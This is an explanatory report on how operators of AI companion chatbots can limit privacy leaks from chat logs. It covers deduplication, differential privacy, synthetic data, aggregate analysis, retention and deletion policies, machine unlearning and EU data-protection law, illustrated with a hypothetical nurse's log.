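Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models with up to 1.5 billion parameters produced a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The researchers also drew a million samples from each of two models trained on the same web text. The model whose developers had first removed exact repeats of 50 or more tokens produced about a twentieth as much of its training text as the other model did.

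Extra passes over the training data can undo some of this benefit. In one of Kandpal and colleagues' models, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often the model reproduced training text. If that pattern continued, a model trained for ten passes would reproduce training text nearly 40 times as often as one trained for a single pass.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), deduplication reduced memorisation only slightly, possibly because the models were trained on the deduplicated text one and a half times. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages that had originally appeared up to about 100 times, but not of more common ones. Filters that remove exact copies or nearly identical documents leave other variants in place.

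Such variants matter most for the nurse, who tells the same story in slightly different words. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested their effect by planting ten versions of a passage in a model's training data. Changing four tokens in the copies lowered the score for detecting that the model had trained on the passage only from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. A few such changes, spread evenly through a passage, got past a filter that removes repeats of 50 tokens.

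The nurse's retellings would differ by more than four tokens, so a model might retain less of them, but an exact-match filter would remove none. An operator could look for retellings within each user's history and keep only one. That would protect her better, but it would also remove examples of someone returning to an old grief, which a companion needs to handle well.

Deduplication takes little compute and can improve a model, but it does not remove a secret that a user mentions only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove private material such as medical records.

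### Learning from ratings

An operator can learn from the nurse's thumbs-up or thumbs-down without training on what she wrote. For example, it can give two versions of a companion to different users and keep the one with the higher average rating. The average reveals almost nothing about her, but the operator also can't use it to find out what she disliked.

To learn more, the operator can train a reward model, which needs the conversation as well as the rating. Pappu and colleagues' results suggest that training the reward model is fairly safe, but less so if the operator then uses the nurse's messages as prompts to train the chat model. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) cites an audit that found traces of particular prompts in models trained with automatic rewards. An operator can avoid this risk by using real chats only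 for the reward model and having staff write the prompts for the chat model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data, such as a message or a user, can change the outcome of training. For any set of possible trained models:

P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the nurse's message was in the training data, the table shows the highest confidence they could reach by examining the model, ignoring δ.

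| ε | e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | Practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε limit. It must be far below one divided by the number of records, because with a δ of one in 1,000, an operator could publish each record with that probability and still meet the guarantee.

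#### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, a computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is a list of changes to the weights that would make the model predict that example better. It averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. The standard private method, DP-SGD, adds two operations:

1. **Clipping.** The computer shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, C. If C is 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5 and leaves one of length 0.4 alone.
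2. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a random number to every entry in the total. The typical size of these numbers is a fixed multiple of C.

Clipping stops the nurse's sentence about the coffin from changing the total by more than C, however unusual the sentence is, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Patterns that thousands of messages share add up, so they remain detectable despite the noise. The computer also picks each batch at random, so an attacker can't know which steps used her sentence. Developers calculate ε and δ from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

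#### Why the unit matters

Suppose an operator protects each message at an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, and the nurse has sent 200 messages. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe the basic rule for protecting a group of k messages:

Group ε = k × ε

Group δ = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Her 200 messages, each protected at an ε of 0.5, give her a total ε of 100. The rule then permits training to produce a particular model up to 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as often with her chats as without them, which guarantees almost nothing. Her δ also passes 1 at the 46th message, and since no probability is greater than 1, any outcome then satisfies the formula and no guarantee remains. To give her an ε of 2 under this rule, the operator would have to protect each message at 0.01, which would take far more noise.

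With an ε of 100, this rule leaves open whether the model will leak her log. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) proves a much tighter bound for DP-SGD. For a fixed δ, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples per person, whereas the older bound grows exponentially. But heavy users still get weaker protection than light ones unless the operator limits how many of their messages it uses or adds enough noise to cover them.

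The operator can avoid this by limiting each user's total influence. At each training step, the computer picks users at random, averages the gradients from each user's messages and clips each user's average. The nurse's 200 messages together can then have no more influence than another user's single message can, even if 15 of them retell the coffin story.

Another approach is to cap the number of examples from each person and add enough noise to protect that many examples per person. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) found that the median number of examples per user worked well as a cap. If the median were 50, the operator would discard 150 of the nurse's 200 messages.

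Per-user protection still has gaps. If the nurse's sister also tells a companion chatbot about the pregnancy, that fact appears in two users' logs, and the guarantee for it is weaker. The guarantee is also weaker for a person with two accounts, who counts as two users.

Chua and colleagues pointed out that most research on differential privacy has protected single examples. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a method for training medical chatbots, still does so by default and treats protection for a whole patient as an extension. An operator that advertises differential privacy should therefore state whether the guarantee covers a single example or a whole person, as well as the value of ε.

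#### What it costs in quality

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, and repeated sequences count separately. A year of companion chats would fill many such sequences. The developers also filtered out some sensitive material before training. They tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, though they detected some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

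The guarantee covers only the pretraining data, which is why Noor and colleagues could still extract details that they had added in fine-tuning.

The loss of quality was large enough that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma also made more factual errors than every ordinary Gemma model tested, averaging 22.0 for accuracy on Wikipedia topics, compared with 26.6 for Gemma 3. Such errors could be dangerous if a user asked her companion about medication.

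Fine-tuning an existing model is a more realistic task for a companion operator. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. With protection per user and an ε from 1 to 64, the fine-tuned model always predicted new posts better than a model with no fine-tuning. The researchers' calculations assumed that they sampled the data at random, but they shuffled it instead, so they warn that the true guarantees may be weaker.

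Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on emails from the energy company Enron, protecting each sender's emails as a group. Half the senders had written no more than two of the emails, but one had written 5,049. The protection made the model's predictions much worse. It worsened them less when the training data were book summaries, grouped by book.

Zhao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning in 2026, with a single prompt as the unit of protection. On maths problems, their model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, kept most of the improvement that ordinary training gives, but on common-sense questions it kept less than half. A program can check the answers to both kinds of question, but not whether a reply comforted a widow.

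| Model and task | Unit | ε | With privacy | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B, school science questions | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 51.8% correct | 71.3% |
| The same models, trivia | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 11.2% correct | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, Enron emails | Sender | 8 | Perplexity 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2, Enron emails | Sender | 1 | Perplexity 33.4 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2, book summaries | Book | 8 | Perplexity 27.0 | 24.1 |
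| Qwen2.5 1.5B, competition maths | Prompt | 8 | 85% of the gain | All of it |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, common sense | Prompt | 8 | 45% of the gain | All of it |

Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each point, so lower is better. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design. All these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the results don't show how much quality a large companion model would lose. Larger datasets should reduce the loss, because the same noise matters less when more people contribute, so an operator with a few thousand users would find it harder to train a good private model than Character.AI would.

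### Synthetic chats

An operator can train one model, a generator, on real chats and then train the companion only on conversations that the generator writes. If the operator trains the generator with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers those conversations and any model trained only on them. Zhao and colleagues state that further processing can't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't use the original data. Such processing can't strengthen the guarantee either, so if it covers only single messages, the nurse's 200 messages are as poorly protected as before.

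Without differential privacy, synthetic chats have no formal guarantee of privacy. A generator that has memorised the lighthouse wedding could include it in a new conversation, and the developer would then train the companion on it.

Having a language model rewrite each real chat is riskier, because the model works directly from the user's text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had four small models summarise invented medical conversations, with instructions to leave out identifying information. Between 39 and 73 per cent of the summaries still revealed the person's disease, and 53 to 63 per cent revealed their gender. The instructions listed names, locations and contact details as examples of what to leave out, so the models may not have treated a disease as identifying. An operator that gave similar instructions would still keep much of what the nurse wanted to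 hide.

Synthetic chats can preserve common ways of talking about grief, but they don't include real people's reactions. If a synthetic chat includes a widow thanking the companion, that doesn't show that a real widow would have found the reply helpful.

### Studying chats in aggregate

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, gives researchers summaries of what many people discuss without showing them individual chats. A language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few chats or users. A larger model then describes each remaining group in a title and two sentences, and another model checks the description for private information. Anthropic's staff might learn that many people ask about living with multiple sclerosis, but not what the nurse wrote.

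*Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic's tool of that name recovered the mix of topics in an invented dataset with 94 per cent accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups that contained private data. But the tool has no formal privacy guarantee, and nobody tried to make it leak during the audit.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 WildChat conversations. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to be grouped with that person's chat and make the group's description reveal the disease. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17 of 100 people and was right every time. With Qwen models, the attacker named one for 65 people and was right for 64 of them. In a related test, the privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave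 away a disease.

The attack was less effective in larger collections. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it worked for only 2 per cent of people, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic analyses millions of conversations, so an attacker would probably need to plant a great many chats. A small companion service would be easier to attack.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions studied Claude conversations through the tool. An outside audit of the pilot failed to re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had not considered outsiders who plant conversations, and that publishing the summaries gives such people a reason to try.

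An operator can reduce what such a tool reveals by using fixed categories. OpenAI's equivalent sorts chats under preset labels and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. The preset labels leave no free text in which a disease could appear, though an attacker might still add accounts to reach the minimum.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with differential privacy that Google researchers built. As *SHIP* (2026) explains, Urania adds noise to the size of each group and to counts of its keywords, then uses the most common keywords. Annamalai and colleagues tested it at an ε of 25, a much weaker privacy setting than developers would normally choose. When their attacker named a disease, it was right 15 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and 58 to 100 per cent of the time at an ε of 50. Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation,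 so someone who talks to a companion every day has much weaker protection than someone who uses it once.

Researchers disagree about how much Urania's privacy protections reduce its usefulness. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which used it to study requests for images, says that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to non-private ones. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania covers fewer topics. The missing topics may be the important ones for safety research. If a companion encouraged five users to stop taking their medication, Clio might discard the group as too small, and Urania's noise might hide it. An operator would need another way to find these cases, such as user reports or a review of chats by authorised staff.

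None of these methods protects the stored logs, which staff, hackers or a buyer could still read. The table therefore covers only what can leak through a trained model or a published summary.

| Method | Threat reduced | Threat left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sensitive chats | Memorisation of the chats left out | Chats the classifier misses | Loses most of a companion's data |
| Deduplication | Extraction of repeated text | Retellings, and secrets told once | Low |
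| Comparing versions by average rating | Memorisation of users' text | Very little | Doesn't show what users disliked |
| Differential privacy per message | Extraction of one message | Facts repeated across a user's messages | Lower quality, more computing |
| Differential privacy per user | Extraction from a whole history | Facts that several users mention | More noise, and a need for many users |
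| Synthetic chats, private generator | The same as the generator's unit | The same as the generator's unit | Lower quality, no real reactions |
| Synthetic chats, ordinary generator | Direct training on real text | Details the generator has memorised | No real reactions |
| Aggregate analysis, as in Clio | Staff reading individual chats | Planted conversations | Can miss rare harms |
| Aggregate analysis with differential privacy | Leaks about one conversation | Leaks about frequent users | Fewer topics, and can miss rare harms |

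## How long to keep chats, and what deletion reaches

An operator can protect its stored logs by deleting chats sooner or storing less to begin with. Large companies publish retention periods (how long they keep a chat before deleting it), but some of the longest apply to copies users never see.

### What the policies allow

The table combines OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Replika's *Privacy Policy* with changes that Google announced in November 2026.

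| Kind of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No fixed limit; up to 30 days after the user deletes it | No fixed limit; up to 30 days after the user deletes it | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 24 months for text, 12 for photos, videos and voice |
| Temporary or incognito | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | About two months | Not mentioned |
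| Used for training | No period given for de-identified chats | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period given | No period given for anonymised excerpts |
| Flagged for safety | Longer if security requires it; no period given | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 | Longer if security requires it; no period given | While the account exists, or longer if a dispute may arise |
| Rated by the user or read by reviewers | No period given | 5 years for rated chats | Up to 3 years | No separate period given |

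Until November, Google kept Gemini chats for 72 hours if the user had turned history off. The new period is about two months and also covers temporary chats, according to International Business Times' *Google Extends Gemini Chat Retention To Two Months, Even With History Off* (2026). Google attributes the change to safety but declined to comment further for Dellinger's *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (2026). Google is also introducing a setting that lets people keep their history while opting out of training, according to McNeal's *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (2026). Previously, one setting controlled both.

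Companion apps are often vaguer about how long they keep chats. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared six romantic AI platforms and found that most kept data "for as long as necessary" or as the law required. Character.AI's policy gave no maximum period in March 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy* (2026). Ma and colleagues compared the policies of six companion platforms and found that Kajiwoto specified 120 days, while Nomi didn't mention retention. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) also found that companion apps' policies left it unclear whether the apps could train models on chats.

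Replika sets specific retention periods, but they differ for a user's messages and the companion's memories of her. The nurse's message about her husband's coffin would expire after 24 months, while a saved memory that she was widowed at 31 would last as long as her account. Replika may delete a free account after a year of inactivity, but never does so if the user has bought anything. If the nurse paid for one month and then forgot about the app, Replika could keep a short summary of her life in its saved memories indefinitely.

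### Why shorter periods help

Deleting chats sooner leaves less text per user, and so fewer clues to combine. In the Reddit film test, accounts with more films in common were much easier to link. The same should apply to chats, although nobody has measured the effect of different retention periods on companion logs.

Old chats also give an attacker material to compare with public posts from the same period. Pham and colleagues' attack on chatbot conversations became less effective as more time separated the known chats from the anonymous ones. If an operator keeps only the past month of chats, an attacker working from forum posts written in 2022 has to match them to chats written years later. If the operator keeps five years of chats, the attacker can compare the posts with chats written at about the same time.

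Finally, a thief or a buyer can take only what the operator still holds. Suppose the nurse sends ten messages a day from 3 February, and a hacker copies the database on 20 June.

| What the hacker gets | 30-day retention | Five-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages on 20 June | 300 | 1,380 |
| Her messages if the breach came after five years of use | 300 | About 18,250 |
| Messages from the table of ten in her invented log | 1 | 10 |
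| Former users' chats | Only from people active in the past month | From anyone active in the past five years |

Under 30-day retention, the only one of the ten messages left is the one about the speech and the photographs. The coffin, the diagnosis, the lighthouse and the night in May have gone, unless she has mentioned them again. The chance that a fact is still in the log depends on how often she repeats it. If she mentions it at random times:

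Chance that the log contains it = 1 − e^(−days kept / average days between mentions)

A fact she mentions every week has a 99 per cent chance of appearing in a 30-day log, compared with 28 per cent for one she mentions every 90 days. If three such rarer facts came up independently, the chance of finding all three would be 2.3 per cent. The chance could be higher, because she might mention her illness and her husband's death in the same bad week. Short retention still does more to hide unusual events, which are the most useful clues, than it does to hide a job or a home town.

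Short retention protects users less when an intruder stays in the system. With 30-day retention, an intruder who copies new messages for 90 days before the operator notices gets up to 120 days of chats. A one-time buyer or a court receives only the chats stored at the time, unless a court orders the operator to stop deleting them.

### The path of a deletion request

Suppose the nurse wants to delete her message of 5 May. In ChatGPT or Claude, she can delete the conversation containing it. The conversation disappears from her history at once and from the main systems within 30 days. If she saved a photograph from it to her ChatGPT library, she has to delete that separately.

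On Replika, she could delete individual memories, but as of April 2026 Replika's *Can I delete my conversations* said users couldn't erase their whole message history without closing the account. Closing it would also end her relationship with the companion. The current policy gives Replika 60 days after closure to delete her profile and memories, but sets no separate deadline for her messages. A European user can also request erasure, and Replika's *GDPR Compliance Right to Erasure* commits the company to answering within a month.

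Six of the eleven romantic chatbots in the Mozilla Foundation review did not give every user a right to delete personal data. According to a clause recorded by ConductAtlas, Character.AI has reserved the right to keep a user-made character active after its creator deletes their account, if other people could use it. If the nurse had written a character based on her husband and shared it, strangers could go on talking to it.

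Deleted messages can remain in backups, which are copies of the database at one moment. Operators usually let a backup expire instead of searching it for one person's messages. OpenAI allows deleted files from workplace ChatGPT libraries to stay in backups for up to 30 extra days. An operator also needs a list of recent deletions to reapply if it restores an old backup after a failure. Otherwise, the nurse's deleted message would return.

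Replika de-identifies conversation data and sends it to outside companies whose models write replies. Its contracts require those companies to delete the data promptly, with exceptions for security and legal compliance. The nurse can't check whether they have deleted it.

A deletion request often doesn't remove reviewers' copies. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from an account. Separating the name from the text protects the user if a reviewer leaks the chat, but the company may then be unable to find the nurse's copy when she asks for its deletion. That copy still mentions the lighthouse and the renal ward, which could identify her.

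Rating a reply can create a longer-lasting copy of a chat. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, when a user gives Claude a thumbs-down, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the user ID before using it. A widow who rates one cold reply about a funeral may therefore lead Anthropic to keep everything she said before it for longer.

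Training sets are easier to change than trained models, so deletion usually affects only future training. Anthropic, for example, leaves deleted chats out of future training, but not out of training already under way or models it has finished. The operator can remove the nurse's message from the next model's dataset, but the current model's weights still reflect it.

To keep a user's message out of the next model, the operator has to start from weights that were never trained on it. If the operator builds version 16 by further training version 15, it carries over whatever version 15 retained. The operator also has to remove replies that repeated the user's story, including any that an earlier model wrote for the new training set.

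### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model without retraining the whole model. The most reliable methods still retrain part of it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues divided a dataset into separate parts, trained a model on each and combined their predictions. If the nurse's chats are all in one of 20 parts, the operator retrains only that part's model, without them. The result contains nothing from her chats. But running 20 language models for every reply would be expensive, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the data.

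Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished weights. A common one reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text to make it less probable, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's abilities. This takes much less computation, but nobody can be sure the text is gone, because the model may have stopped producing it only in the situations the developer tested.

*MUSE* (2024) tested eight methods for removing the effects of chosen texts from a trained model, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts the model had been trained on. The methods often made the model worse at other tasks and worked poorly when removal requests were repeated. A companion service with a million users could receive such requests every day.

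Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can also bring back text the model was supposed to forget. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and 83 per cent after rounding to four bits per weight. The rounding apparently erased the small changes that had suppressed the text.

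*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested unlearning against an attacker who knew some of the removed facts and fine-tuned the model on them. This restored 88 per cent of the model's original accuracy on other removed facts, which the attacker could not have guessed from the first set. The facts came from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning may look more robust in tests on facts added later. This suggests that a developer could more easily remove companion chats used in fine-tuning. But the nurse's sister, who knows part of her story, would be in much the same position as the attacker.

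Unlearning can still be useful when a model is already repeating somebody's address and retraining would take weeks. But it is a poor substitute for leaving a chat out of the training data, and it can't change copies of the weights that other people have downloaded.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data, which goes further than most deletion policies. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

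In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without parental permission, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on shoppers, also required it to delete images and the models built with them.

The case closest to companion chats involved Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and, when parents asked it to delete them, failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon paid $25 million. The order required it to delete certain recordings and barred it from training algorithms on them.

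None of these orders made a company destroy a large general-purpose language model, which would cost far more to replace than Kurbo's algorithms. A companion operator could limit its exposure by recording which chats went into each model and keeping a copy of the model from before it was trained on any user's chats. If a regulator later found that the operator had obtained some chats improperly, the operator could rebuild from that copy instead of starting over.

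### Designs that hold less

An operator can store names and payment details in one database and chats in another, linked only by a random code. A hacker who gets only the chats has to identify users from the text. The operator can still use the code to find and delete the nurse's messages, which Google can't do for reviewed chats it has disconnected from accounts. Google also generalizes location data to an area larger than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, but the nurse's log would still include the name Port Ellery if she typed it.

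Encryption can extend deletion to backups. The operator encrypts each user's chats with a different key and stores the keys apart from the backups. When a user closes their account, the operator destroys their key, and every copy encrypted with it becomes unreadable. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and it doesn't delete unencrypted excerpts sent to reviewers.

For copies used in research or training, the operator can change the pseudonym regularly. If the nurse gets a new code each week, a reader can't use a code to connect February's anniversary with March's diagnosis. The operator must also destroy the table that links the codes. An attacker may still regroup some sessions by content, as Pham and colleagues did, especially if the nurse mentions the renal ward every week.

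If the operator changes the codes too early, it can no longer tell which chats belong to one person. It needs to know this to cap each person's share of the training data, remove retellings of the same story and honour deletion requests. It should therefore apply the cap, remove the retellings and allow a waiting period for deletion requests before it changes the codes.

The app can also keep the history on the user's phone. If the model runs there too, the operator never needs the text, but a phone can run only a fairly small model. If the model runs on a server, the app has to send it the latest message and whatever history it needs, and the operator can delete both after the reply. Keeping the history on the phone protects the nurse from a breach at the company, but it protects her less from a partner who knows her phone's passcode.

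Private processing lets a server run the model without letting the operator read the chat. Meta announced an incognito chat of this kind in 2026, a year after describing such a system for WhatsApp. The phone checks that the server is running approved code inside a protected area of the processor, then encrypts the message so that only this code can read it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Meta. The server doesn't keep the message after replying.

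Users still have to trust the hardware and whoever checks the code. In 2025, several groups of researchers extracted secrets from such protected areas with physical access to the servers. This is much harder than copying an open database of chats, and it wouldn't recover years of messages that the server never stored.

### Abuse reports, court orders and memory

Operators have good reasons to keep some chats. A person who is grooming a child or planning violence may reveal it only over several conversations, and an investigator can't examine deleted ones. Anthropic's policy is to keep flagged chats longer than others. An operator could go further by deleting ordinary chats after 30 days and giving only a small safety team access to flagged ones.

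Safety filters are likely to flag conversations about sex, violence and suicide, which is a problem for companion services. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one chat in 200. If the errors are independent, a user with 400 chats a year has an 87 per cent chance of having at least one kept for longer. The operator should have someone check each flag promptly and restore the normal deletion date if the flag was wrong. If the operator needs only a record of repeated violations, it can keep the safety score and delete the text.

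Courts can override a retention policy. From mid-May 2025, the publishers' lawsuit required OpenAI to preserve deleted and temporary ChatGPT chats, which angered users who had thought those chats were gone, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The obligation to preserve new chats ended in September and never applied to business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their text. An operator can't promise to defy a court, but it can keep less data that a court could order it to preserve, and store any chats under a legal hold separately from those it uses for training.

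Many users want a companion to remember events such as a wedding or a bereavement, which requires some record of them but usually not every message. The app could keep short notes that the nurse can read, correct and set to expire. It could encrypt them with a key on her devices and send the server only those it needs for the next reply. Because the notes collect the most identifying facts in one place, they need more protection than the chats. She would also need a way to recover the key if she lost her phone, because without it the app couldn't decrypt its notes about her husband.

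## When the law treats a chat log or a model as personal data

The nurse's right to have her chats deleted depends on whether they are personal data. Suppose Port Ellery is in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company with truly anonymous chats needs no legal basis to use them, doesn't have to answer deletion requests and can keep them forever. US law is more fragmented, but many of its rules also exempt data that nobody could reasonably link to a person.

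### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if the company holding the data, or somebody else, could identify her by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost, the time needed, the technology available and how it is developing.

Regulators and companies long disagreed about whose means of identifying a user count when deciding whether a chat log is personal data. If anyone's means count, a coded log is personal data for everyone who has a copy, as long as the operator can still look up the code. If only the holder's means count, the same log can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice addressed this question in September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution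 Board* (*EDPS v SRB*).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each marked with a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them comments would go to Deloitte. The case arose under a separate regulation for those institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

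The Court held that the comments were still personal data for the SRB. They might not be for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data. The risk of identification has to be insignificant, for instance because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

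If a company sends coded data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal under the GDPR for that recipient and, as regards the transfer, for the sender too. The Court also explained in a press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

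### One log, three holders

Applied to the nurse's log, the judgment gives different answers depending on who has it and what else they have.

| Holder | What it has | Is the log personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The log, her account and the code that links them | Yes |
| Labelling contractor | Single messages in random order, on a computer with no web access | Possibly not |
| Labelling contractor | The whole log and a web browser | Probably |
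| Buyer of the business | The log and her account | Yes |
| Buyer of coded chats only | The log and its own customer records | Yes, if it could match them |

The comments sent to Deloitte were far less revealing than a companion log. They answered seven questions in limited space, and the SRB grouped them by theme and sent only one copy of any duplicates. A contractor who reads the nurse's whole log could search for a lighthouse wedding on 14 June and find her in the photographs. The Court considered this kind of search in an earlier case, where it asked whether readers could identify the unnamed subject of a press release by combining the release with information on the internet.

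The operator could make the contractor promise not to identify anyone. That would reduce the risk, but a contractual promise may not be enough, because the Court referred to identification prohibited by law. The operator also keeps its own duties when it hires a contractor, since it remains responsible for work done on its instructions.

A buyer such as the one bidding for Character.AI would receive the user accounts along with the chats, so it couldn't plausibly call the chats anonymous. A company that bought only pseudonymous chats might plausibly call them anonymous until it compared them with its own records.

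In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines based on the judgment. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes their approach as "relative", meaning that anonymity depends on who holds the data. One criterion, as the law firm William Fry describes it, is that nobody should be able to link a record to the same person's record in another dataset "with certainty or high likelihood". Another is that nobody should be able to draw an inference that is both specific and meaningful. A company that fails a criterion must analyse whether the failure would let somebody identify people in practice.

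A year of companion chats would often fail both tests. Lermen and colleagues linked many accounts with high precision, and a log that mentions a neurologist and fatigue supports a specific inference about the user's illness even if she never names it. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026.

### Health and sex life

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from using several kinds of data, including data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a commercial companion chatbot, the most relevant exception is explicit consent. The company also needs one of the ordinary legal bases in Article 6. One of these, legitimate interest, allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights, but it isn't an exception to Article 9.

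The Court of Justice has read these categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they include data that reveal a person's sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of a spouse. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that when a company collects data together and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The nurse's messages about MS and the night in May would therefore bring the rest of her log under Article 9 unless the operator could separate them. Article 9 also covers the information about her colleague's sex life and her sister's pregnancy. The colleague and the sister could not have consented, because they don't know about the chats.

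### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that couldn't identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

The second part departs from *EDPS v SRB*. If a contractor that can't identify the nurse passes her coded log to a data broker that can, the GDPR covers the transfer under that judgment. But under the Commission's wording, the contractor could argue that it never handled personal data.

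In a joint opinion in February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Supporters of reform think the concept is already too wide. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that regulators had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret any new exemption narrowly.

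EU member states settled their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on pseudonymisation. A September Council draft seen by MLex had also kept the general definition, but stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. An earlier Council paper proposed moving the "reasonably likely" test from the recitals into the binding text and having the EDPB specify when pseudonymisation works well enough.

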